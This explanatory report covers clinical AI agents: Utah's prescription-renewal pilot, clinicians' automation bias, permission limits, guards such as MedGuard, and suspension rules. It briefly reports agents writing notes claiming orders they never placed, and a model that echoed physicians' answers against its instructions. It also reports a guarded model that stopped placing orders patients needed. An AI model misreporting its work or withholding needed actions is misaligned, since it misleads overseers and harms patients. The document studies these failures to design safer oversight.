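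According to the state's memo, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But physicians routinely check potassium and kidney function in people who take spironolactone, which is on the list. The memo proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, another diuretic, but not for spironolactone.

The office acknowledged that a full record is most useful in long-term illness, which is the kind of care the pilot covers. Still, it recommended encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video visit, rather than requiring them to do so. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the drug list, and adding questions about bleeding and regular physician visits for people on blood thinners such as apixaban. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s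 Visit In One State* (2026).

### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

| | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
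|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| System passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought it was too cautious |

Working alone, the system would have sent the 65 renewals in the top right straight to the pharmacy. The physicians wanted more information about them, such as laboratory results, which is the gap critics had pointed to.

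When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But this method can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and a second physician might have questioned some of those too.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests its recommendations were not unusual, but it doesn't prove they were safe, because the physicians relied on information the system had collected. If it had failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the physician might not have known about it either. Also, the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent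 evaluation.

Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cites its own study of 500 urgent telehealth visits, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The study measured agreement with clinicians, and its patients came with urgent complaints, not requests to renew long-term drugs.

At three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Even if all 250 patients in phase 1 finish without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%. That rate would be for a system with a physician checking every renewal.

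In October, ten months after the pilot's launch, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve each prescription renewal. The pilot has therefore not yet produced evidence about renewals without case-by-case review, which it was meant to test.

### Wider use before those results

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned about "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she was concerned that a vendor could greatly change a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah has since approved other companies' systems for its program. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new pilots, for prescription refills, pelvic floor exercises and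 acne treatment.

The acne system, made by Nolla Health, can write a patient's first prescription for a drug. It analyses a scan of the patient's face and their medical history, and can choose among eight creams, gels or other skin treatments. HealthDay reports that a physician will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

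## Does review by a clinician catch an agent's errors?

Clinicians who review AI output catch some errors but miss many. In one experiment, physicians who had the right answer abandoned it about a third of the time when the software's answer was wrong. In another, inexperienced radiologists misread four out of five mammograms when the software's suggestion was wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and stored images, and most of it concerns advice rather than orders drafted by an agent.

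Human-confirmed execution (A2) relies on this kind of review. When the agent queues an order to stop the woman's spironolactone, the physician should refuse it if it is wrong. To do that, the physician needs time to check the order, access to the information behind it, the skill to judge it and the authority to refuse it.

### A trial with deliberate errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half received the model's normal recommendations.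 For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians given normal recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. It was probably larger on the three flawed cases alone, at about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three.

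Participants in the trial could choose whether to consult the AI's advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation that did make this comparison. The 223 healthcare professionals in it were much less accurate with incorrect advice than they were unaided.

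### Does the reviewer have time?

People are most likely to skip checking a machine's advice when they have a lot else to think about, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The review covered aviation and military systems as well as medicine.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then received AI advice and could change their estimates. In 38 of 560 assessments, an expert switched from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, the advice corrected a mistake. Experts made harmful switches in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make their errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those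 where the advice was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts missed the AI's errors.

An agent's work takes longer to check than a single number. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task. A physician who spent ten seconds checking each call would need about seven minutes per task, or about two hours and 20 minutes for 20 tasks.

### Can the reviewer see what went wrong?

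If the agent orders potassium because it read another patient's chart, its note will give that patient's low potassium result as the reason, so the order and the note will agree. A physician who reads only the order and the note cannot find the error. LLM judges that saw only an agent's final answer had the same problem.

In *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, Kantor (2026) points out that an agent's output may depend on dozens or thousands of model responses that the user often never sees. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

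*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that showing physicians the evidence behind an answer can backfire. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

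The table covers the cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In 15 of those 17 cases, the physician thought a citation supported CORA. The numbers are small, and a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more willing to see support in the citation. Citations were still useful on average, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters saw support and 66% of the time when they didn't.

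### Does the reviewer have the skill, and keep it?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
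|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI system was fictitious, so these figures show how radiologists respond to advice they are told comes from AI, not how they work with a real product.

Reviewers may also lose skill if software does the routine work for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done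 without it in the three months after.

Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and in 22.4% afterwards. This relative drop of about a fifth remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. The study was also observational, so something else that changed at the centres could explain the drop.

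Several physicians wrote to the journal about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that clinicians who rely on a good tool may move their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if they can no longer cope when the tool fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried and cited research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps. Three of the study's researchers replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

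A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used the software and 30.0% after they stopped. This measure would miss a decline limited to smaller polyps, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

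*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among endoscopists who had trained with detection software, but the study included only six people.

The evidence on deskilling is therefore mixed, and it comes from one visual task. Kantor is concerned about the longer term. Today's clinicians learned medicine before AI was widespread, so we may be at "peak oversight", and later generations may supervise work they never learned to do themselves. Neither colonoscopy study could test this, because nearly all participants had learned the procedure without AI.

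### Can the reviewer say no?

Disagreeing with software has consequences for clinicians on a ward that it doesn't have for volunteers in an experiment. Approving an order may take one click, while refusing it can mean writing a reason, making another plan and keeping a patient waiting. If the agent was right, the refusal is on record. In the hospital where drafted orders go through after thirty minutes unless someone objects, a busy physician can miss the chance to refuse. Employment can matter too, since the physicians who reviewed prescription renewals in Utah's pilot worked for the company that made the system.

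### What earlier software shows

Hospitals have long relied on clinicians to filter the output of software. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are reasonable because the alert is irrelevant to the patient, but the habit of dismissing alerts makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

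Clinicians can also trust software too much. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study of cases in which ECG machines wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. In another study it cites, incorrect alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors.

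Clinicians are more likely to trust a good agent too much, because people learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong and to trust one that is usually right. If an agent drafts 20 orders a day for a physician and 1% are wrong, the physician will receive about one wrong order a week.

Clinicians seem to read messages that LLMs draft for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. But an edit may only change the tone, so these findings don't show how many errors clinicians caught.

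*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a randomized trial of AMIE. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant invented information. They usually identified these errors, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the true rate of invented information could be higher than 6.5%, since that figure includes only what the cardiologists noticed.

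### How many errors get through?

If *e* is the share of the agent's orders that are wrong and *m* is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, then the share of orders that are still wrong after review is

*e* × *m*

If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewing clinician misses 30% of its errors, errors reach patients in 1.5% of cases. Suppose the agent's error rate falls to 1%, but the clinician now trusts it and misses 80% of its errors. Errors then reach patients in 0.8% of cases, which is only about half the earlier rate even though the agent makes a fifth as many errors.

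| Agent's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15 |
| 2% | 80% | 16 |
| 1% | 80% | 8 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The second row shows that a better agent can lead to slightly more harm. The number of orders also matters. If a hospital gives the agent twice as many orders because its error rate fell from 5% to 1%, 16 errors get through instead of 15.

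These miss rates are illustrative, but they fall within the range researchers have found. The dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong, and the radiologists misread between 55% and 80% of mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Reviewers may also become less careful as an agent improves, but this is less certain. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show how much difference those suggestions made.

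Reviewers can also turn a correct order into a wrong one. If they do this to a share *f* of the agent's correct orders, the total share of wrong decisions is

*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

When the agent's error rate *e* is 1% and the reviewer misses a share *m* of 80% of those errors, review removes 2 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 orders. If the reviewer wrongly blocks or changes more than 2 of the 990 correct orders, review creates more errors than it removes. Blocking a correct order may be less harmful than approving a dangerous one, so a hospital would need to consider how harmful each kind of error is as well as how often it occurs.

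### The case against relying on review

Clinicians make many mistakes when they work without an agent. The dermatology physicians answered 71% of questions correctly on their own, and reviewers in Kenya found treatment errors in more than half of ordinary visits. Care that involves an agent could still be safer than the care patients receive now, even if reviewers miss some of the agent's errors.

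In some studies, the model also did better alone than physicians did with its help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians working with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

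These results suggest that requiring a physician's approval could make some decisions worse. But the tests used written cases, which already contain the relevant facts, ordered by someone who knew what mattered. A physician on the ward can notice that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests, or that the blood sample came from the wrong arm. The tests don't measure this knowledge, so they probably undervalue the reviewer.

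Review can also become a formality. Kantor warns against a "checkbox nod to a human-in-the-loop". If a physician has ten seconds per order and can't see the underlying results, the approval click adds little safety but puts the physician's name on the error. The hospital and the vendor may find it easier to blame the physician than to fix the agent. This risk is a good reason to measure whether review works, but it doesn't justify removing review from an agent whose own error rate is unknown.

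### Designs that might make review work

One option is to ask for the clinician's view before the software's answer can influence it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 physicians using a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. However, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

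This trial doesn't support asking the clinician first, but it didn't test whether clinicians catch errors. The model alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), so following it usually helped. A fair test would include deliberate errors, as Qazi's trial did.

Everett and colleagues also found that the model copied the physicians, although it had been told to analyse each case independently. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received the physician's answers with the case, and 3% of the time when it didn't. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a physician more confident in a mistake, so an agent should save its own plan before it receives the physician's.

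Some direct evidence supports warning clinicians about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both, the trial can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the benchmark score. The three LLMs may also be better at spotting errors that researchers inserted than errors that LLMs tend to share.

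Explanations of AI recommendations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. Showing the patient's data may work better than showing the software's reasons. If ordinary code, rather than the agent, fetched the woman's latest potassium level and displayed it on the order screen, the physician could see a level of 6.1 beside an order for more potassium.

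A hospital can also plant test errors among the real orders, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors give reviewers a reason to stay alert and let the hospital measure *m*, which it otherwise can't know. About 80 planted errors would be enough to measure a 30% miss rate to within 10 percentage points. If a physician approved a planted order, the software would have to cancel it before it took effect. If the miss rate were high, the hospital could reduce what the agent may do, in line with Liu and Liu's proposal to downgrade or suspend actions when the conditions that justify them no longer hold.

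To protect clinicians' skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of their performance with and without it.

The time a proper check takes limits how many orders a physician can review. If each check takes three minutes and a physician has an hour a day, the physician can review 20 orders. A hospital could make that hour cover more cases by sending the physician only the uncertain ones. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, this would have halved the number of cases to review. About 18% of the cases sent to the clinician contained an error, compared with 9% of all cases, so the reviewer would have had more reason to look closely. But no clinician would have checked the rest, and if the agent could place orders in those cases, it would be working at A3.

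## What limits should be built around an agent's actions?

A hospital can decide what an agent may do alone by considering how badly a wrong action could hurt the patient, whether staff could undo it, and how much time they would have to do so. Ordinary software can then check each action before it takes effect. In simulations, such checks prevent some errors but miss many others. One safeguard also stopped a model from finishing tasks it had completed without the safeguard.

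### Sorting actions by risk

A wrong appointment wastes a morning, while a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. But even a dangerous error may do no harm if someone corrects it early enough. The time to spare is

time until harm − time until someone notices − time needed to fix it

If an error takes longer to detect than to cause harm, the harm comes first. Suppose too much insulin causes dangerously low glucose after four hours. A patient who measures glucose once a day may find out too late, while the sensor of a closed-loop pump leaves nearly the full four hours to respond.

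*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI that controls robots and other devices. Under this test, a system should be given authority only if it is competent and staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and keep the damage within bounds. The test also suits orders, because a physician can cancel an order for an anticoagulant (a blood thinner) in seconds, but that doesn't reverse a bleed in the brain.

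The table applies these ideas to five actions. A hospital would need to adapt it to its own patients and staff.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch data | Loss of privacy, or a later decision based on the wrong record | They can't undo the disclosure | Agent acts alone, for this patient only |
| Book a visit | Wasted time, or a delay if the problem is urgent | Usually | Agent acts alone, but urgent symptoms go to a clinician |
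| Order a repeat blood test | A needle stick and a small cost | Yes, until someone draws the blood | Agent acts alone under a protocol that caps the number of tests |
| Change an insulin dose | Seizure or death from low glucose | Only partly, after the injection | Agent makes small changes within a range set for the patient |
| Start an anticoagulant | Fatal bleeding | Not once bleeding has started | A clinician approves every case |

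*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, requires a clinician's approval for every clinical order, which would include the blood test. That rule is easy to enforce, but it takes up reviewers' attention with harmless orders. The guide accepts review after the fact for actions that are easy to reverse and too numerous to approve one by one, if unusual cases can be detected reliably. A repeat potassium test under a strict protocol could meet those conditions.

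Waiting for approval can also harm a patient. Someone with a clot in the lung may need an anticoagulant within the hour, so the approval rule needs a deadline after which the software alerts a second clinician.

### A written scope of practice

Nurses and pharmacists work within a scope of practice, which defines what they may do and under whose supervision. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a viewpoint article published in June 2026, proposes an "automation scope of practice" for software. A hospital first splits a workflow into tasks and gives each one a tier. It then checks whether a task needs stricter review, based on how severe, urgent or hard to reverse an error would be, how uncertain the evidence is, and whether the software may work less well for some groups of patients. Finally, it decides who may act on the output and who must approve it.

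Tier 0 contains tasks that a hospital should never delegate to software, such as choosing a treatment or a chemotherapy dose. At tier 1, the software drafts notes or summarizes results for a clinician to check. Tier 2 covers analysis, such as flagging a drug interaction, that a physician must accept before anyone acts on it. At tier 3, the software may carry out predefined steps such as scheduling follow-up visits. A task moves to a stricter tier if the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete.

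In their November article on the five autonomy levels, Liu and Liu adapt this document to record an agent's permissions and their conditions. An entry for the potassium agent might allow one repeat test within 24 hours of a result above 5.5, exclude patients on dialysis, and name the physician responsible for the result. The agent would lose this permission whenever the laboratory's connection to the record failed.

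Neither article tests the proposal in a hospital, and assigning the tiers can be harder than it looks. One tier 3 task is helping to prioritize "stable outpatient referrals", but someone has to determine that the patient is stable. If the agent wrongly judges a patient to be stable, it also removes the stricter review that the patient needed. Stability should instead be determined by the referring clinician or by a fixed rule based on vital signs.

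### Limits on access and orders

Telling a model in its instructions never to exceed 30 units of insulin doesn't guarantee that it will comply. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore proposes that the agent only suggest each step, while separate software decides whether to permit it.

The first limit is least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the data and functions its task requires. SMART on FHIR, a system for granting access to health records, can restrict an agent to certain types of record for certain patients. This can prevent an agent from opening another patient's chart or changing a drug when its job is to book visits. However, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), connections to EHR systems typically grant broad access, so hospitals have to narrow it before the agent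 retrieves anything. Access limits can't stop an agent from misusing a function it needs. Limits that are too tight can also cause errors. For example, an agent that could read the woman's potassium results but not her medicine list would miss the spironolactone.

Lists of permitted drugs and dose ranges restrict what the agent can order. Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded visits into chart updates, can use only predefined types of command, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). A dose range can catch a tenfold overdose, but it lets through a normal dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

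Small permitted changes can also add up to a large one. If an agent may raise insulin by two units at a time, five increases add ten units. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) argues that hospitals must govern the whole sequence of an agent's actions. For insulin, this means capping the total change over a week as well as each individual change.

Many safety rules are hard to turn into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an 88-rule safety policy that Hong and colleagues wrote for agents in MedAgentBench. They hand-coded checks for only 23 of the rules. An automatic method covered more, but software that blocks tool calls can't stop an agent from giving dangerous advice in conversation or failing to place a needed order.

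Independent interaction and allergy checks guard against mistakes in the agent's own reasoning. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug must collect signed confirmations from the EHR, a drug-interaction checker and a service that verifies the prescriber's licence. Each confirmation applies to one intended prescription and expires after a set time, so the agent can't invent one or reuse an old one. But the interaction checker can only consider medicines in its data, so it won't find a problem with the woman's potassium-based salt substitute if nobody recorded it. The checker also doesn't determine whether the patient needs the prescribed drug.

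### Checks on data and completed orders

An agent's copy of the record may be hours old, so a freshness check fetches the key results again just before an order goes out and stops the order if they have changed or are too old. The check should measure a result's age from the time of the blood draw, not the time of the report. A recent result can still be wrong, for example if blood cells burst in the tube, so the software also needs to compare it with the patient's earlier results.

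After an agent places an order, the software should look up the order in the record before the agent reports success. This check would catch many of the failures in PhysicianBench where an agent described an action in its note but never carried it out. It confirms only that the order exists, not that the order was a good idea or that anyone has drawn the blood or given the drug.

### Handover, logs and suspension

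A handover rule sends a case to a clinician when specified conditions are met. In a hypothetical warfarin example, Dinc and Ardic would have an agent notify staff immediately about a critical clotting result, schedule a review for a borderline one, and get a human's consent before changing any dose. Such rules work for dangers that someone foresaw and that appear in the data. They fail when nobody is available to take the case, so each rule should specify which role takes it and who the backup is.

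Logs help staff find out what happened and which other patients an error affected, though they don't prevent the first error. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends recording which agent opened a patient's record, whose record it was, which part it opened, when, and what it did as a result. The log should also keep the record system's replies, because the LLM judges in Ghafouri's study often flagged correct runs when they didn't have those replies.

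When something looks wrong, automatic downgrade means a human must again confirm the agent's actions before they are carried out, while suspension stops the agent completely. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a design in which measured outcomes determine how much autonomy an agent has. Its developers built it using de-identified records and do not claim that it improves safety in real care.

It is difficult to choose how many errors should trigger a suspension. Suppose an agent makes 100 dose changes a week, on average 1% of them are wrong, and the hospital suspends it after three errors in a week. If staff notice every error, the agent will be suspended in about 8% of weeks even when its error rate has not changed. If the rate triples to 3%, the agent will be suspended in only about 58% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

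Suspending an agent also leaves its work for staff to do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to decide in advance who may pause an agent and how staff will take over its work, and to rehearse the changeover. A rehearsal may reveal, for example, that the backup plan depends on someone who doesn't work at night.

### How many errors do the checks prevent?

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding checks one at a time. Six agents, including ones running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, prepared radiology documents for simulated patients. In many cases, the researchers added a misleading statement to an outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. They classed an error as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient's care.

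| Checks | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% |

Together, the rules and the LLM checker reduced serious errors by about a third. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. In one case, a CT scan showed a clot in the lung, but nobody had told the treating team. The agent listed a different finding, from an X-ray the day before, as "communicated in person" on the CT summary. That could have made staff think someone had already passed on the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because its source belonged to another examination, so the agent removed it and asked for the clot to be reported in person.

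The remaining errors weren't mainly due to agents failing to read the right document. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it. Access limits and freshness checks can't fix an agent's misjudgment of a document it has read.

Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have been harmless. The agents could revise them, and the checks didn't detectably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed. If a hospital sent every blocked action to a clinician instead, about two in three of those interruptions would be unnecessary.

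### MedToolFault and MedGuard

Limits also have to work when the record system fails. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (November 2026) presents a test for such failures and a safeguard against them. The test, MedToolFault, places a program between the agent and a simulated record, and the program changes the record's replies in six ways. The safeguard, MedGuard, checks the replies before the agent uses them.

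| Fault | What the agent encounters | MedGuard's response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term that it used to accept | Looks up the current term and corrects the request |
| Temporary failure | The server returns an error | Tries again a limited number of times |
| Old or incomplete data | The reply contains an old result or omits some results | Fetches the results again and follows links to further pages |
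| Wrong patient | The reply contains another patient's results | Checks the patient's identity and fetches the right record |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result disagrees with the final one | Checks the source and keeps the final result |
| Unclear outcome of an order | The server times out without confirming the order | Checks whether the order exists before sending it again |

In the last case, the same timeout message appears whether or not the order went through. An agent that always retries may order a drug twice, while one that never retries may leave the patient without it. MedGuard lists matching orders before and after the attempt. It accepts exactly one new order as a success and tries once more if it finds none. In 60 runs where the order had gone through, one version of the Qwen3 model created 51 duplicates when it simply retried and none with MedGuard.

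This method assumes that new orders appear immediately and that nobody else is placing the same order, but both assumptions can fail in a busy hospital. When the researchers made a saved order appear late, the guarded agents failed all 60 runs with each of four models. When another program placed a matching order at the same time, GPT-OSS failed half of its 120 runs even with the guard.

A separate program then checked each run for a correct answer, the required change to the record, and the absence of forbidden changes, such as duplicate orders or orders for the wrong patient. A run counted as a success only if it passed all three checks, and as unsafe if it contained a forbidden change. A run that left out a necessary order counted as a failure, but not as unsafe.

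Across nine setups of small open-weight models, agents without the MedGuard guard failed 32% to 68% of the runs with faults, even on tasks they could complete when there were no faults. MedGuard raised the success rate on these tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points, but further tests on more varied tasks gave mixed results.

| Model and tasks | Successes without the guard | With the guard | Unsafe runs without the guard | With the guard |
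|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, acting on data from another source | 519 of 732 | 726 of 732 | 62 of 435 | 0 of 435 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, same tasks | 481 of 732 | 297 of 732 | 12 of 435 | 0 of 435 |
| Ministral-3-8B, tasks with changed decision conditions | Not comparable | About 23 points higher on average | 172 of 504 | 307 of 504 |

The unsafe counts include only runs in which the task required an action, so their totals are smaller. With the guard, neither GPT-OSS nor Qwen3.5 had any unsafe runs, but Qwen3.5 also stopped placing many orders that patients needed. Even without faults, its successes fell from 125 to 69 of 138.

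The researchers traced the problem to MedGuard's error messages. When Qwen3.5 sent an invalid request, MedGuard replaced the server's detailed explanation with a general message that verification had failed. The agent then repeated the invalid request and never placed the order. Passing on the original explanation might solve this, but the researchers didn't test it.

Ministral had the opposite problem. Its overall success rate rose because of tasks that required no action, while its unsafe runs on tasks that did require one increased from 34% to 61%. Developers should therefore report successes, unsafe actions and omissions together, with separate results for tasks that require an action and tasks that don't.

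These tests used small models, and clinicians had not newly reviewed the rules. A run counted as unsafe if the agent broke one of those rules, whether or not that would have harmed a patient.

### One insulin dose, check by check

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. His physician lets an agent adjust the dose within a range of 14 to 30 units, by at most 2 units every three days. His morning glucose has been around 140 mg/dL for two weeks. Today the meter shows 412, because he peeled an orange before testing and juice on his finger mixed with the blood. The agent proposes 26 units.

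The proposal is within the agent's access limits, since adjusting his insulin is its job, and within the dose range, since 26 units is below 30. The interaction and allergy checks find nothing wrong with a drug he already takes, and the reading passes the freshness check because it is five minutes old. The limit on each change blocks the proposal, but the agent can revise it to 22 units, which would pass every check so far.

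A plausibility rule catches the error. The reading of 412 is more than double his recent average, so the software asks him to wash his hands and test again. The second reading is 143, and the dose stays at 20. If the second reading had also been above 300, a handover rule would have sent the case to a clinician the same day, because such a high level can have a cause that a small dose change won't fix.

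An unexpectedly low reading needs a different rule. If the meter showed 38, the software should tell him to take sugar immediately and then test again, or to get emergency help if he couldn't swallow safely. Taking sugar after a false low reading does little harm, while waiting to retest after a real one could be fatal.

A month later, his glucose has risen and the agent correctly raises the dose to 22 units, but the server times out. If the new order went through and the old one is still active, his medicine list shows two doses, and he might inject 42 units. The software therefore has to confirm that he has exactly one active order for long-acting insulin, for 22 units, before it sends him the new instructions.

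The log keeps both readings from the morning of the orange, so the patient's physician can see why the dose didn't change. If implausible readings keep appearing, the agent can no longer change the dose without approval, because the meter may be faulty. If this happens on a Saturday, an on-call nurse receives the alert and decides what the patient should inject that evening.

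## What evidence should an agent produce before it is allowed to act?

A hospital should give an agent permission for one kind of action at a time and ask for more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. Testing usually starts with past records, then moves to live data, supervised use, a comparative trial and long-term monitoring. An agent that does well at every stage before launch may still cause rare harms, because ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases without an error.

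### What each stage can show

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past records | How often the agent's choice matches a reference answer, over thousands of cases | What would have happened to the patient after a different choice |
| Silent deployment | Whether the agent copes with live data, including gaps and delays | How staff respond, or how the agent handles the results of its own actions |
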